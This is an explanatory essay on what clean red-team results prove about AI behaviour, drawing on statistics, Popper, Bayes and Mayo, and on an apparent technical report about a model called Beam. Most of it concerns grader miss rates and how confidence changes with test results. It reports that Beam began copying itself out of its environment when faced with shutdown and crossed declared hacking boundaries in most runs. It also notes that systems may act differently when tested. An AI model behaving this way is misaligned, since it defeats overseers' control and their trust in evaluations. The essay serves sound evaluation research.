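# How much confidence an AI system's behaviour earns by passing adversarial tests

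## What is being claimed when an AI system has passed adversarial testing?

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system to find out whether an attacker could make it misbehave. A campaign of such tests is usually called red teaming, a term from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, and it spread quickly through the AI industry after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Large developers now attack their own systems before release and publish some of the results.

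When adversarial attacks on an AI system fail, developers, customers and regulators infer something about how the system will behave in use. How much they are justified in inferring depends on the claim being made. "It passed red teaming" can mean several quite different things, and the same test record may support some of them well and others hardly at all.

### Three kinds of claim

A behavioural model is a prediction of what an AI system will do under stated conditions. "When members of the public use this assistant through the company's website, it gives weapons instructions in fewer than one conversation in a million" is a behavioural model. "This assistant is safe" is not, because it specifies neither a behaviour nor any conditions, so no observation could contradict it. An adversarial test is a test designed to make the system violate the behavioural model. *Toward an evaluation science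 for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls for similar discipline across the field, with hypotheses that a test could contradict and consistent measurements that carry over to other settings.

Some claims about an AI system's behaviour concern its capability, meaning what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability and fail to show it in a test. Other claims concern propensity, meaning what the system tends to do when it has the chance. Others concern the robustness of its safeguards, meaning how much skill, time and repetition an attacker needs to make the system do what it normally refuses to do.

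Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers all three. Beam is an open-weight system, so anyone may download its trained parameters and run them. On a capability test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 systems and well above the human reference score of 31%. Given harmful requests about biological weapons, it refused or steered to something harmless 83.3% of the time. A reader who saw only the refusals might suppose that Beam lacked the knowledge. The knowledge score, however, doesn't show what Beam does with what it knows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers on this point, because they rely mostly on capability assessments, which do not directly measure the risk a system poses.

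Propensity depends heavily on the stated conditions. The security company Gray Swan gave Beam hacking exercises with a declared boundary. Beam stayed inside the boundary in all five runs when it could solve the exercise there, but crossed it in four out of five when the only solution lay outside. Five runs are few, but the difference is large enough that any general claim about Beam's respect for boundaries is useless unless it specifies whether the exercise could be solved inside them.

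### "Never" and "less than once in a million"

Behavioural models also differ in how a counterexample affects them. "The assistant never reveals a user's password" is a universal claim, so one failure refutes it. "The assistant reveals a password in fewer than one conversation in a million" is a claim about the failure rate, the probability that one trial under the stated conditions produces the failure. One failure in ten million conversations is consistent with that claim, since a rate of one in a million would produce about ten. One failure in 10,000 conversations gives strong grounds to doubt the claim without contradicting it, because a run of that length would contain a failure only about 1% of the time if the true rate were one in a million.

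Test results for safeguards often mix the two. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts at each scenario, and Reflection reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In biology and chemistry, attempts rarely succeeded and the attacker broke fewer than half of the scenarios. In cyber offence, influence operations, general harmful content and hijacking through planted instructions, attempts also rarely succeeded, but the attacker broke most scenarios. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. These results are therefore consistent with the claim that attacks on Beam seldom work, but not with the claim that a persistent attacker will get nowhere.

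### How a campaign runs

A testing campaign starts with a threat model, which specifies who the attackers are, what they want, what access they have and which outputs count as failures. Testers then attack the system, by hand or automatically, and a person or a program grades each output. The developers fix what they can, usually by further training, and the testers attack again. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is just for show unless the organisation tracks the faults, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not created new ones.

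Reflection's in-house campaign made more than 2,000 attack attempts over 96 hours, organised into 19 families of attack. The company drew the attackers' goals from its own safety policy. Staff attacked by hand, automated attackers widened the coverage in some harm categories, and the safety team read the violations the automated attackers produced. Two contractors, Handshake and Mercor, added 1,000 and 500 hours of human red teaming across 13 harm categories. Reflection used failures from earlier rounds in Beam's training.

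Training a system to resist the attacks found in testing improves it but makes later test results harder to interpret. If one of those attacks fails in a retest, the repair worked for that attack, but the result doesn't show how the system responds to attacks it wasn't trained on. Later changes can also undo part of a repair. Reflection trained a separate safety version of Beam and then merged it with a version trained for coding and other agent work. During the last stage of safety training, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merger then removed 4.4% of the refusals and restored 9.9% of the compliance. Tests run before the merger therefore measured a somewhat different system.

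### What Reflection concluded

Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) described Beam as still in final red teaming on 6 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 16 October. In its technical report, dated November, Reflection concludes that Beam "maintains rigorous safety without compromising performance". Under its own framework, it rates the risk as Limited in biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

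The Limited rating means that, relative to comparable open-weight systems, Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or widen the range of threats. Reflection also weighed factors outside Beam, such as the practical barriers to building a weapon. A system with quite weak safeguards could receive this rating if comparable systems had equally weak safeguards and as much relevant knowledge.

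The in-house campaign contributes less to these conclusions than its size suggests, because Reflection publishes no count of successful attacks for it. Two thousand attempts with no successes would support a very different behavioural model than the same number with two hundred successes. Hours, attempts and attack families measure how hard the testers looked. In its conclusion, Reflection lists red teaming, along with data filtering and training, as one of the ways Beam came to refuse harmful requests. Using a campaign this way is legitimate and does not require estimating a failure rate.

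### What a clean result assumes

A clean result, meaning a run of tests in which nobody observed the failure they were looking for, means less than it seems to. In one series of 560 trials, Beam ran with a protective instruction in place and carried out none of the hostile commands that testers had planted in the material it read. Reflection notes that zero failures in these trials does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks or in other environments.

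In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the set-up, so a failed prediction does not by itself show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong. Similarly, when an AI system appears to fail a test, the grader may have made a mistake. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated classifier that flagged 34 responses which the study's human labeller had passed. A simple phrase check identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

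A clean result can occur because the claim about the system is true and the test is good, or because the claim is false and the test is bad. Misreading a clean result is more dangerous than misreading a failure, because nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. To credit the system, a reader has to assume at least that the tested version is the released one, that elicitation was strong, that the tests resemble actual use, and that the grader catches failures.

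The first assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Reflection's contractors attacked variants of the separate safety version as well as the final Beam, and the company does not say how many of the 1,500 hours went to each. It did check the compressed versions it released with the full one, and each refused harmful requests at a rate within a percentage point of the full version's (88.5% and 89.7%, against 88.9%). But it also offers Beam as a base for others to train further, and the test results apply only to the model as it was before that training.

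Elicitation is the effort to bring out a behaviour that the system may be able to show. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have little access, information or time, which lowers the confidence their results deserve. Weak elicitation can produce a perfect score. Reflection placed several systems in a scenario where an impending shutdown gave them an occasion to copy themselves out of their environment. Some of Beam's competitors never did so because, according to the transcripts, they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Beam did notice, and began to copy itself so that it could finish the job. The inattentive systems therefore look better behaved in the scores. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions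 a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual form, a fault discovered only after release. It concludes more generally that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

The tests must also resemble use. A difference between the inputs and conditions of the tests and those met in use is usually called distribution shift. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system. For AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that results about how an agent tends to behave can become outdated, because the set of counterparties has no limit and the environment keeps changing. A system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently,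 and no amount of extra testing of the same sort would reveal this.

### A grader that misses half

A grader that misses failures makes a bad assistant more likely to pass. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *c* the share of failures that the grader catches. The grader then registers failures at the rate *cp*, and the chance that *n* independent attacks all look clean is (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. Suppose an assistant that fails once in 5,000 attacks is attacked 10,000 times, so that two attacks succeed on average. The run looks clean 14% of the time with a perfect grader and 37% of the time with one that misses half of all failures, which makes the assistant nearly three times as likely to pass. With the weaker grader, the tester also has to double the upper limit on the failure rate that a clean run would otherwise support.

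A grader can plausibly miss half of the successful attacks. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated graders over the same 1,040 responses from two older open-weight systems, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under attack. One person labelled the responses and counted 48 successful attacks. Wan and colleagues treat those labels as a reference point, not as the truth. One classifier missed 21 of the 48, and another missed 35. The table applies the catch rates of four of the graders to the assistant that fails once in 5,000 attacks, on the assumption that people remove the false alarms.

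| Grader | Share of failures caught | Chance that 10,000 attacks look clean |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 85% | 18% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 32% |
| Grader that misses half | 50% | 37% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 58% |

A high rate of agreement with human judges does not guard against this. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 successful attacks, nearly three quarters of the total, and raised 45 false alarms. It still agreed with the labeller on 92% of the 1,040 responses, because when failures are rare, a grader can miss most of them and still agree on most responses. Reflection reports 91.5% agreement between human annotators and the judge program for its conversational tests. It also reports a more informative score of 0.8 after correction for chance, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21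 on a closely related measure. Neither of Reflection's figures gives the share of failures missed, and the company gives no grader accuracy for the in-house campaign. Its safety team did review the automated attackers' violations by hand, but reviewing flagged outputs can only remove false alarms, not find failures that nobody flagged.

The formula also gives too favourable a result because it treats misses as random. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 attacks requested misinformation such as fake news. If a grader misses every failure in a category, a system that fails only in that category will appear to have no failures, however many attacks are run.

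### Ten thousand attacks, ten million conversations

Suppose an assistant has withstood 10,000 independent attacks with no observed failures and is about to serve ten million conversations a day. Rewording one attack 10,000 times would not count as independent testing. The developer's behavioural model is that the assistant produces a certain harmful output in fewer than one conversation in a million. Even if that is true, a rate just under the limit means almost ten failures a day. The test record is a thousandth the size of the first day's traffic, and it takes statistical analysis to determine how low a failure rate that many clean trials can support. Most of the ten million conversations will come from people who aren't trying to attack the assistant, so the average conversation will be easier than the average test, but some will contain things that no tester thought of.

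One possible verdict is provisional acceptance. The claim has survived serious attempts to break it, so the developer may use it as a basis for action until something refutes it, without having to believe it. On this view, a clean test record does not justify saying that the claim will probably hold tomorrow. The rival verdict is justified expectation, meaning that the record is a good reason to expect the claim to hold in future conversations, perhaps with a number attached.

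The difference between provisional acceptance and a justified expectation matters when an insurer asks how many failures to expect in the first month. With only provisional acceptance, a developer can only list the attacks the system withstood. A developer who claims a justified expectation can answer "fewer than 300", but must then defend the grader, the elicitation, the tested version and the similarity between the tests and 300 million real conversations.

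## Does surviving a test make a claim more probable, or only not yet refuted?

An assistant's test record covers past conversations, but the developer and the insurer want to know about future ones. Philosophers call reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify it. Every induction assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't establish this, because a world whose regularities end tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience doesn't establish it either, because the argument "the future has always resembled the past, so it always will" relies on the same assumption. A developer who defends red teaming on the ground that systems which passed it last year went on to behave well is also assuming that the future will resemble the past, so the defence is circular.

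The philosopher Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that passing a test never makes a claim probable. Bayesians calculate how much passing a test should change a person's confidence in a claim. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that passing a test can justify a claim if the test was good at finding errors, but that this justification isn't a probability.

### Popper on corroboration

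Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* recounts how Popper restated Hume's circle as an infinite regress. A principle of induction is not a truth of logic, so only experience could support it. Inferring it from experience would itself be an induction, which would need a higher principle to justify it, and so on without end. Popper therefore set out to describe science without induction. In his account, scientists propose a conjecture, deduce predictions from it and try to refute it. If a prediction fails, and the instruments or the grader are not at fault, the conjecture is false. If the prediction comes true, the scientists have learned only that the test gave them no reason to discard the conjecture.

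Popper called a theory corroborated when it had withstood severe tests, but he denied that corroboration made it true or even probable. He described a theory's degree of corroboration as "merely [...] a critical report on the quality of past performance". He also did not think that scientists want probable theories, since the easiest way to be probably right is to claim very little. "The assistant never reveals a password" rules out more than "the assistant never reveals a password when asked in English", so it is less probable, but also more useful and easier to refute. Mayo (2018) notes in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* that Popper assigned a probability of zero to laws that cover the whole universe.

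Some tests are harder to pass than others, and in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) Popper gave a measure of the difference:

P(e given h and b) / P(e given b)

Here *e* is the test result, *h* is the hypothesis, and *b* is the background knowledge, which is everything the testers take for granted. The top of the fraction is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability given the background knowledge alone. The ratio is large when the hypothesis predicts something that would otherwise be surprising. Suppose the hypothesis is that an assistant has no fault of a certain kind. If the testers ask it ten polite questions, almost any assistant would pass, so both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1. If the testers are experts who find such a fault in nine assistants out of ten, a clean result has a probability of only about 0.1 given the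 background knowledge, and the ratio is close to 10.

Popper called this ratio the severity of the test. This report uses "severity" in Mayo's sense, to mean the probability that the test would have exposed the fault if the claim were false. Popper also thought no formula was sufficient, because a result corroborates a hypothesis only if it comes from a sincere effort to overthrow it, and he did not believe anyone could formalise sincerity.

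### Acting on a report about the past

In *Rational Prediction* (1981), the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that Popper had neglected people who have to act on predictions. Any test record is compatible with countless claims that disagree about the future. The same results from October fit both "the assistant refuses weapons requests" and "the assistant refuses weapons requests until New Year", a difficulty behind Nelson Goodman's famous riddle. Popper advised preferring the claim that has stood up better to criticism. Salmon left open whether this is good advice for theorists, who can learn a good deal from a false prediction, but a person who has to stake something on a prediction needs it to be true. Salmon argued that if corroboration only reports past performance, it gives that person no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

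Popper's colleague John Watkins replied that a person who must act on one of two hypotheses, when the consequences give no reason to prefer either, should choose the better corroborated one, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that the person could also toss a coin, or count the letters in each hypothesis and choose the shorter. Watkins must have meant that there is nothing else *rational* to go on, but they were disputing whether corroboration is a rational guide to the future.

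Popper distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it. He argued that nobody should rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is reliable. But people have to choose, and he knew of nothing more rational than choosing the theory that had best survived critical discussion. Salmon pointed out that a believer in fortune cookies could say much the same, because if no method of prediction has any justification, none is more rational than reading the cookie. He also thought it did not help Popper and Watkins that statements about corroboration do not describe the future. The rule "act on the best corroborated theory" still decides which predictions people act on, so someone has to justify it.

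Salmon's argument is stronger than Watkins's, at least for AI systems. Watkins allows that in practical life the stakes may rightly override corroboration. But a developer weighing a month's delay against the harm a faulty assistant would do needs some estimate of how likely that harm is, and corroboration as Popper defines it doesn't help produce one.

In a 1974 essay, Imre Lakatos, an admirer and colleague of Popper, asked him to add a minimal inductive principle to his philosophy, namely that a better corroborated theory is probably closer to the truth. Without such a principle, Lakatos argued, the game of conjecture and refutation has no connection with learning about the world. Trying to support the principle from experience restarts Popper's regress, so Lakatos proposed holding it as a conjecture. On this view, a developer may expect a well-tested assistant to go on behaving well, but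 that expectation depends on an assumption that red teaming has not tested.

Salmon suspected that Popper had been relying on something similar, because Popper was a realist who believed the world contains regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a post on a blog for Popper's followers, replies that realism is itself only a conjecture, which people may keep as long as it withstands criticism. This clears Popper of inconsistency, but it leaves the person who has to act in the same position as Lakatos did.

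The philosopher Alan Musgrave offers a subtler defence, which distinguishes a reason for believing a claim from a reason for the claim itself. Pascal's wager, for instance, is meant to give people a reason to believe in God without giving any evidence that God exists. Similarly, Musgrave argues that if a hypothesis has withstood serious criticism better than its rivals, that is a good reason to believe it, but not evidence that it is true or probable.

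Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, accepts Musgrave's distinction between a reason to believe a claim and a reason to think it true, but denies that it helps. A patient may tolerate a treatment better if she believes that she can will her disease away, which gives her a reason to believe it even if it is false. Musgrave needs a reason to think that believing the best-tested claim serves the aim of getting things right, and he concedes that his defence of this rule is circular. Mayo also objects that "best tested" is a comparison, so the first hypothesis anyone puts forward is automatically the best tested so far, even if the tests were feeble. A company that has run one careless test campaign on one assistant could therefore claim that Musgrave's rule supports its conclusions. The distinction is of no use to an insurer, who has to pay when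 the system fails even if it was reasonable to believe that it would not.

### What a clean result does to a probability

A Bayesian starts with a probability that the system is faulty, called the prior, and revises it after seeing the test result. Suppose half of a batch of 2,000 assistants have a certain fault. A test catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so 100 of the 1,000 faulty assistants pass, along with 950 of the 1,000 sound ones. Since 100 of the 1,050 assistants that pass are faulty, passing lowers the probability that an assistant has the fault from 50% to about 9.5%.

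If the test catches only 10% of faulty assistants, 900 of them pass along with the same 950 sound ones, and the probability of a fault falls only to 48.6%. The two clean results might look identical in a company's report, but they have different likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. A clean result is 9.5 times as probable from a sound assistant as from a faulty one on the stronger test, but only 1.06 times as probable on the weaker test. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test that the assistant is sound equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

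Popper's measure is closely related. With even prior odds, a clean result on the stronger test has a probability of 0.95 if the assistant is sound and 0.525 overall, so his ratio of the two is 1.81. Multiplying the 50% prior probability that the assistant is sound by 1.81 gives 90.5%, the same as the Bayesian's answer. Popper could accept the ratio and still deny that passing a test makes a law more probable, because he gave universal laws a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the ratio. His reason for doing so applies to laws about an unlimited number of cases, and is much weaker for a claim about the next ten million conversations with one assistant.

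Repeating a test helps only to the extent that the second run can find what the first one missed. The table starts from even odds each time and assumes that false alarms are independent across runs.

| Clean results | Chance that a sound assistant passes | Chance that a faulty assistant passes | Probability of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that catches 90% | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
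| One test that catches 10% | 95% | 90% | 48.6% |
| Two independent tests that each catch 90% | 90% | 1% | 1.1% |
| A test that catches 90%, then a repeat that catches a tenth of what it missed | 90% | 9% | 9.1% |
| 42 independent tests that each catch 10% | 12% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

Passing an independent second test reduces the probability of a fault from 9.5% to 1.1%. Passing a repeat that shares most of the first test's blind spots reduces it only to 9.1%. If the repeat has exactly the same blind spots, every faulty assistant that passed once will pass again, so the second clean result adds no evidence. Running the same library of attacks every week has this problem, as does sending the outputs of a new campaign to the old grader. As the last row shows, it takes 42 weak tests to match a single strong one. Those tests have to be independent of each other, and by then most of the sound assistants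 will also have failed because of false alarms.

These calculations need a prior and a catch rate. Testers can measure the catch rate only by running their test on systems they know to be faulty.

### Where the prior comes from

The even odds were a convenient assumption with no derivation behind them. A clean result on the stronger test leaves a 48.6% chance that this assistant has the fault if 90% of assistants of this kind have it, but only a 1.2% chance if 10% do. Two people who agree on every detail of the test can therefore disagree about whether to release the assistant after the same clean result, without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

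Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, quotes the statistician Egon Pearson, who recalled that he and Jerzy Neyman knew that inferences must use prior information. They built their methods without it because they so rarely saw a way to put reliable numbers on it. Some Bayesians reply that the prior is like a premise in logic, and that a theory of inference doesn't have to guarantee that its premises are true. This describes the theory fairly, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects that the developer chose a prior that would justify releasing the system on schedule.

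The other standard reply is that evidence eventually overwhelms the prior. In the example, after three independent clean results on the stronger test, the person who began at 90% gives the fault a probability of about 1%, and the person who began at 10% gives it about 0.01%. Both would probably release the assistant. But this agreement requires the tests to be independent. If the second and third tests have the same blind spots as the first, they add little evidence, and the two people remain almost as far apart as they were after one test.

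Bayesian calculation also faces Hume's problem of induction. It treats the fault as a lasting property of the assistant, so an assistant that is sound in October is still sound in November. Leaving "sound until New Year" out of the hypotheses is already an assumption about the future, and Bayes' theorem is then used to work out what follows from it.

### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo wants to keep Popper's emphasis on severe testing but drop his refusal to draw conclusions from it. On her account, data are good evidence for a claim if the claim fits the data and the test would probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, says the probabilities in her account describe how often a method of testing would expose an error, not how probable a hypothesis is. In the example above, the claim that the assistant has no fault passes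 the stronger test with a severity of 90% and the weaker one with a severity of 10%, and neither figure depends on a prior.

Her example from biology is much like a clean result. In the twentieth century biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Stanley Prusiner, who studied a group of fatal brain diseases, kept finding protein in his infectious samples but no nucleic acid, and at first he assumed he had made a mistake. But the samples also stayed infectious after ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants, all of which destroy viruses and bacteria. If the samples had contained nucleic acid, at least one of these treatments should have ended the infection. Treatments that attack protein did end it. The agent's survival was good evidence that it lacked nucleic acid because the same methods had destroyed so many other infectious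 agents.

Mayo thinks Popper could not say this. A test is severe in her sense if it reliably finds errors. That is a claim about how the test would perform in other cases, and Popper did not allow himself to make such claims. She recalls a letter in which he told her he regretted not having studied statistics.

The severity of a test depends on the claim as well as on the test. Suppose the assistant has withstood 10,000 independent attacks without failing. If its failure rate were one in 1,000 or higher, there would have been at least a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure, so the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 has passed a very severe test. The same run is a very weak test of the claim that the rate is below one in a million, because even at one in a million there was only a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

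A test's severity also depends on how the claim and the data were produced. For example, retesting a system on attacks already used to train it is not a severe test of its general robustness. Some philosophers would therefore forbid testing a hypothesis on data used to construct it. Mayo agrees with the motive, but she considers the rule neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. The same retest is a severe test of the narrower claim that the training worked against those attacks.

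### Alternatives that no test has ruled out

A severe test must be good at exposing error in whatever way the claim might be false. Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, argues that no test of a general theory in science can meet this requirement. Newton's theory of gravity passed its tests for two centuries, but Einstein's theory, which replaced it, predicts the same results for those tests to within the accuracy of the instruments. Newton's theory would therefore have passed them even if Einstein's were true, so none of them was severe on Mayo's definition. This holds even though nobody had thought of Einstein's theory at the time.

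Roberts describes a way to construct such rivals. Take any theory and add a further force that is negligible wherever anyone has run an experiment and large elsewhere. The two theories predict the same results for every test so far, but different results elsewhere in the universe. The same method works for claims about AI systems. A rival to "the assistant never gives weapons instructions" is "the assistant gives weapons instructions only when a request contains a certain phrase", where no tester has tried that phrase.

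A Bayesian can dismiss most of these rivals by giving them low priors. Mayo doesn't use priors, so she tests smaller claims instead. Experiments can show that a theory is free of a particular error even if they never test the whole theory. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this "balkanization" and considered it a change of subject. Roberts objects that even the smaller claims depend on assumptions that nobody has severely tested.

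His example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the sun to test whether its gravity bent their light by the amount Einstein had predicted. The most cautious claim they could make was that the stars appeared in different positions on two sets of photographic plates. Stronger claims required more assumptions. To say that the light had bent as it passed the sun, they had to assume that nothing else between the stars and the earth had bent it, such as a cloud of dust acting as a lens. To say that the sun always bends light by this amount, they also had to assume that the sun was not in an unusual state that day.

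Red-team claims likewise depend on more assumptions as they become broader. "The grader flagged none of these 10,000 outputs" depends on almost none. "None of these outputs was harmful" depends on the grader's accuracy. "Attackers will rarely succeed in use", the only one of these claims of much interest to the public, also depends on how well the testers elicited harmful behaviour, whether the tested version matches the one in use, and how closely the tests resemble use.

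Roberts proposes that testers state the severity of a test relative to a list of assumptions. He recognizes that anyone could then claim a severe test of anything by choosing the right assumptions. He would therefore be impressed only by assumptions that make it possible to measure something, and that independent measurements of the same thing could show to be wrong. One such assumption is that an assistant has a stable failure rate under given conditions. It allows a team to estimate the rate, and if a second team with other attackers and another grader gets a very different figure under supposedly the same conditions, something in the assumptions is wrong.

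This is a good proposal for red teaming, whatever its merits for physics. Roberts's objection is also less damaging to claims about failure rates than to claims that a system will never fail. As he grants, a claim about a frequency can be false only if the frequency is different, and testers can work out how likely they were to notice. That reasoning covers only the population they sampled from, so the phrase nobody tried is still a threat if users are more likely to type it than testers were.

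### Base rates

The best-known objection to Mayo is that a claim can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. The philosopher Colin Howson illustrated this with a medical test that is wrong 5% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Suppose one person in a thousand has the disease, and a randomly chosen person tests positive. The claim that this person is ill has passed a severe test, because only 5% of healthy people test positive. Yet the probability that the person is ill is only about 2%, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Ignoring how common something is before the test is called the base-rate fallacy. According to Spanos (2010), who defends Mayo, her critics say the fallacy undermines severity altogether.

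The same thing can happen with red teaming. Suppose that 999 of every thousand assistants have a weakness that an attacker will eventually find, and that a red-teaming campaign finds a weakness in 95% of those. An assistant in which the campaign finds no weakness has passed with a severity of 95%. If sound assistants always pass, about 51 of every thousand assistants will pass, and 50 of them will have a weakness.

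Mayo first replies that Howson has applied her method to the wrong kind of problem. When people know the real frequency of a disease and draw a patient at random, under standard statistical methods they should use that frequency, and she would use it too. Dethier checks this against the founders of those methods and modern textbooks, and finds that she is right. He considers the charge that her kind of testing commits the fallacy a misunderstanding.

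The philosopher Peter Achinstein makes a more careful version of the objection in *Induction and Severe Testing* (2010). He agrees with Mayo that whether a result is evidence for a claim is an objective, empirical matter. But he wants evidence to provide a good reason to believe the claim, and he doesn't see how passing a test can do that if the claim is still very improbable afterward.

Achinstein and Mayo disagree about an imaginary student named Isaac. He gets high scores on a battery of tests that only 5% of unprepared students could match, which seems good evidence that he is ready for college. But he comes from Fewready Town, where only one student in a thousand is ready. If that figure is the prior, the probability that Isaac is ready rises from 0.1% to about 2%, and Achinstein concludes that the scores are not a good reason to believe he is ready. Mayo (2014), in *Comedy hour at the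 Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*, replies that the town's figure describes how often students drawn at random would be ready, and is not a probability for Isaac, who either is ready or isn't. She adds that on Achinstein's reasoning this kind of test could never have provided evidence that Isaac is ready, because low scores would have counted against him even more than high ones. On the same reasoning, a student with identical scores from a town full of well-prepared students would count as ready.

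Dethier thinks that Mayo's position is stronger than her critics allow. Someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, yet doesn't know that it will, because they would believe the same thing if it were the winner. Severity measures whether the belief would have been different had the facts been different, which knowledge requires and high probability doesn't guarantee. But Dethier does not think that Isaac's case settles the matter for anyone who doesn't already agree with Mayo.

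For AI systems, the dispute depends largely on whether a relevant base rate exists. In the discussion under Mayo's post, a reader asked how she would treat two patients with the same result on the same test, one of them from a place where tuberculosis is common. She replied that there are many ways to divide up the populations people come from, and that they give very different answers. The same difficulty arises for an AI assistant, which can be grouped with all chatbots, with those from the same developer, or with those trained by the latest method. These groups may have very different failure rates, and Mayo is right that none of those rates is automatically the probability that this assistant is faulty. But if nearly every earlier system that passed a similar campaign turned out to be breakable after release, a developer would be reckless to ignore that record. Treating it as evidence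 that the campaign is less severe than its designers believed is consistent with Mayo's account.

### The next conversation

On all three accounts, passing an easy test earns very little confidence. A clean result on the test that catches 10% of faulty assistants scores 1.03 on Popper's ratio, where 1 means that the result did not test the claim at all. The same result lowers a Bayesian's probability that the assistant is faulty from 50% to 48.6%, and Mayo would say that the claim has passed with a severity of 10%. The accounts differ when the insurer asks what to expect next month.

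A strict Popperian can list the attacks that the assistant has withstood and recommend acting on the best-tested claim, but cannot say how likely the assistant is to fail in future. A Bayesian can estimate that probability. Suppose that a faulty assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations and a sound one never fails. After a clean result on the stronger test, the chance that the next conversation goes wrong is about one in 10,500. This gives an average of about 29,000 failures over a month of 300 million conversations, but the insurer should not plan for that number, because all the conversations are with the same assistant. There is a 90.5% chance that it is sound and will have no failures, and a 9.5% chance that it is faulty and will have about 300,000.

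Mayo would decline to give the 9.5%. She could say the evidence warrants the claim that the failure rate is below some limit, if the tests would very probably have revealed a higher rate. This claim covers future conversations as well as past ones, so it is a justified expectation, which is more than Popper was willing to accept. It applies only under the conditions the tests sampled.

Norton offers a way to think about those conditions. He holds that particular facts about a subject justify inferences within it, and that nobody has managed to justify a universal rule of induction because none exists. For an assistant, the relevant facts might be that the developer hasn't changed the model since the tests and that users send it much the same requests as the testers did. After checking both, a follower of Mayo would want to know how often the campaign finds existing faults, and a Bayesian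 would also want to know what proportion of assistants have such faults.

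## How low a failure rate can clean tests establish?

When an assistant has passed *n* independent tests without a failure, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the assistant that withstood 10,000 attacks, the limit is three failures in 10,000 conversations, 300 times the rate the developer wants to claim.

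### The rule of three

With a grader that catches every failure, *n* independent trials at a failure rate of *p* are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the failure rate is below 0.03% has passed with a severity of 95%.

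At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 3,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out 3,000. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million conversations, the developer would need three million clean tests. If one test failed, the 3 in the rule would become 4.7, and the developer would need 4.7 million tests with only that failure to support the same limit. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the 3 to 4.6 for a clean run.

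### The chance of another clean run

The rule of three doesn't say how probable it is that tomorrow's conversations will all go well. For that the insurer needs a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the tests. Averaged over all those rates, the probability of *n* clean trials is the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + *m* clean trials is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next *m* trials are clean after *n* clean ones:

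(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

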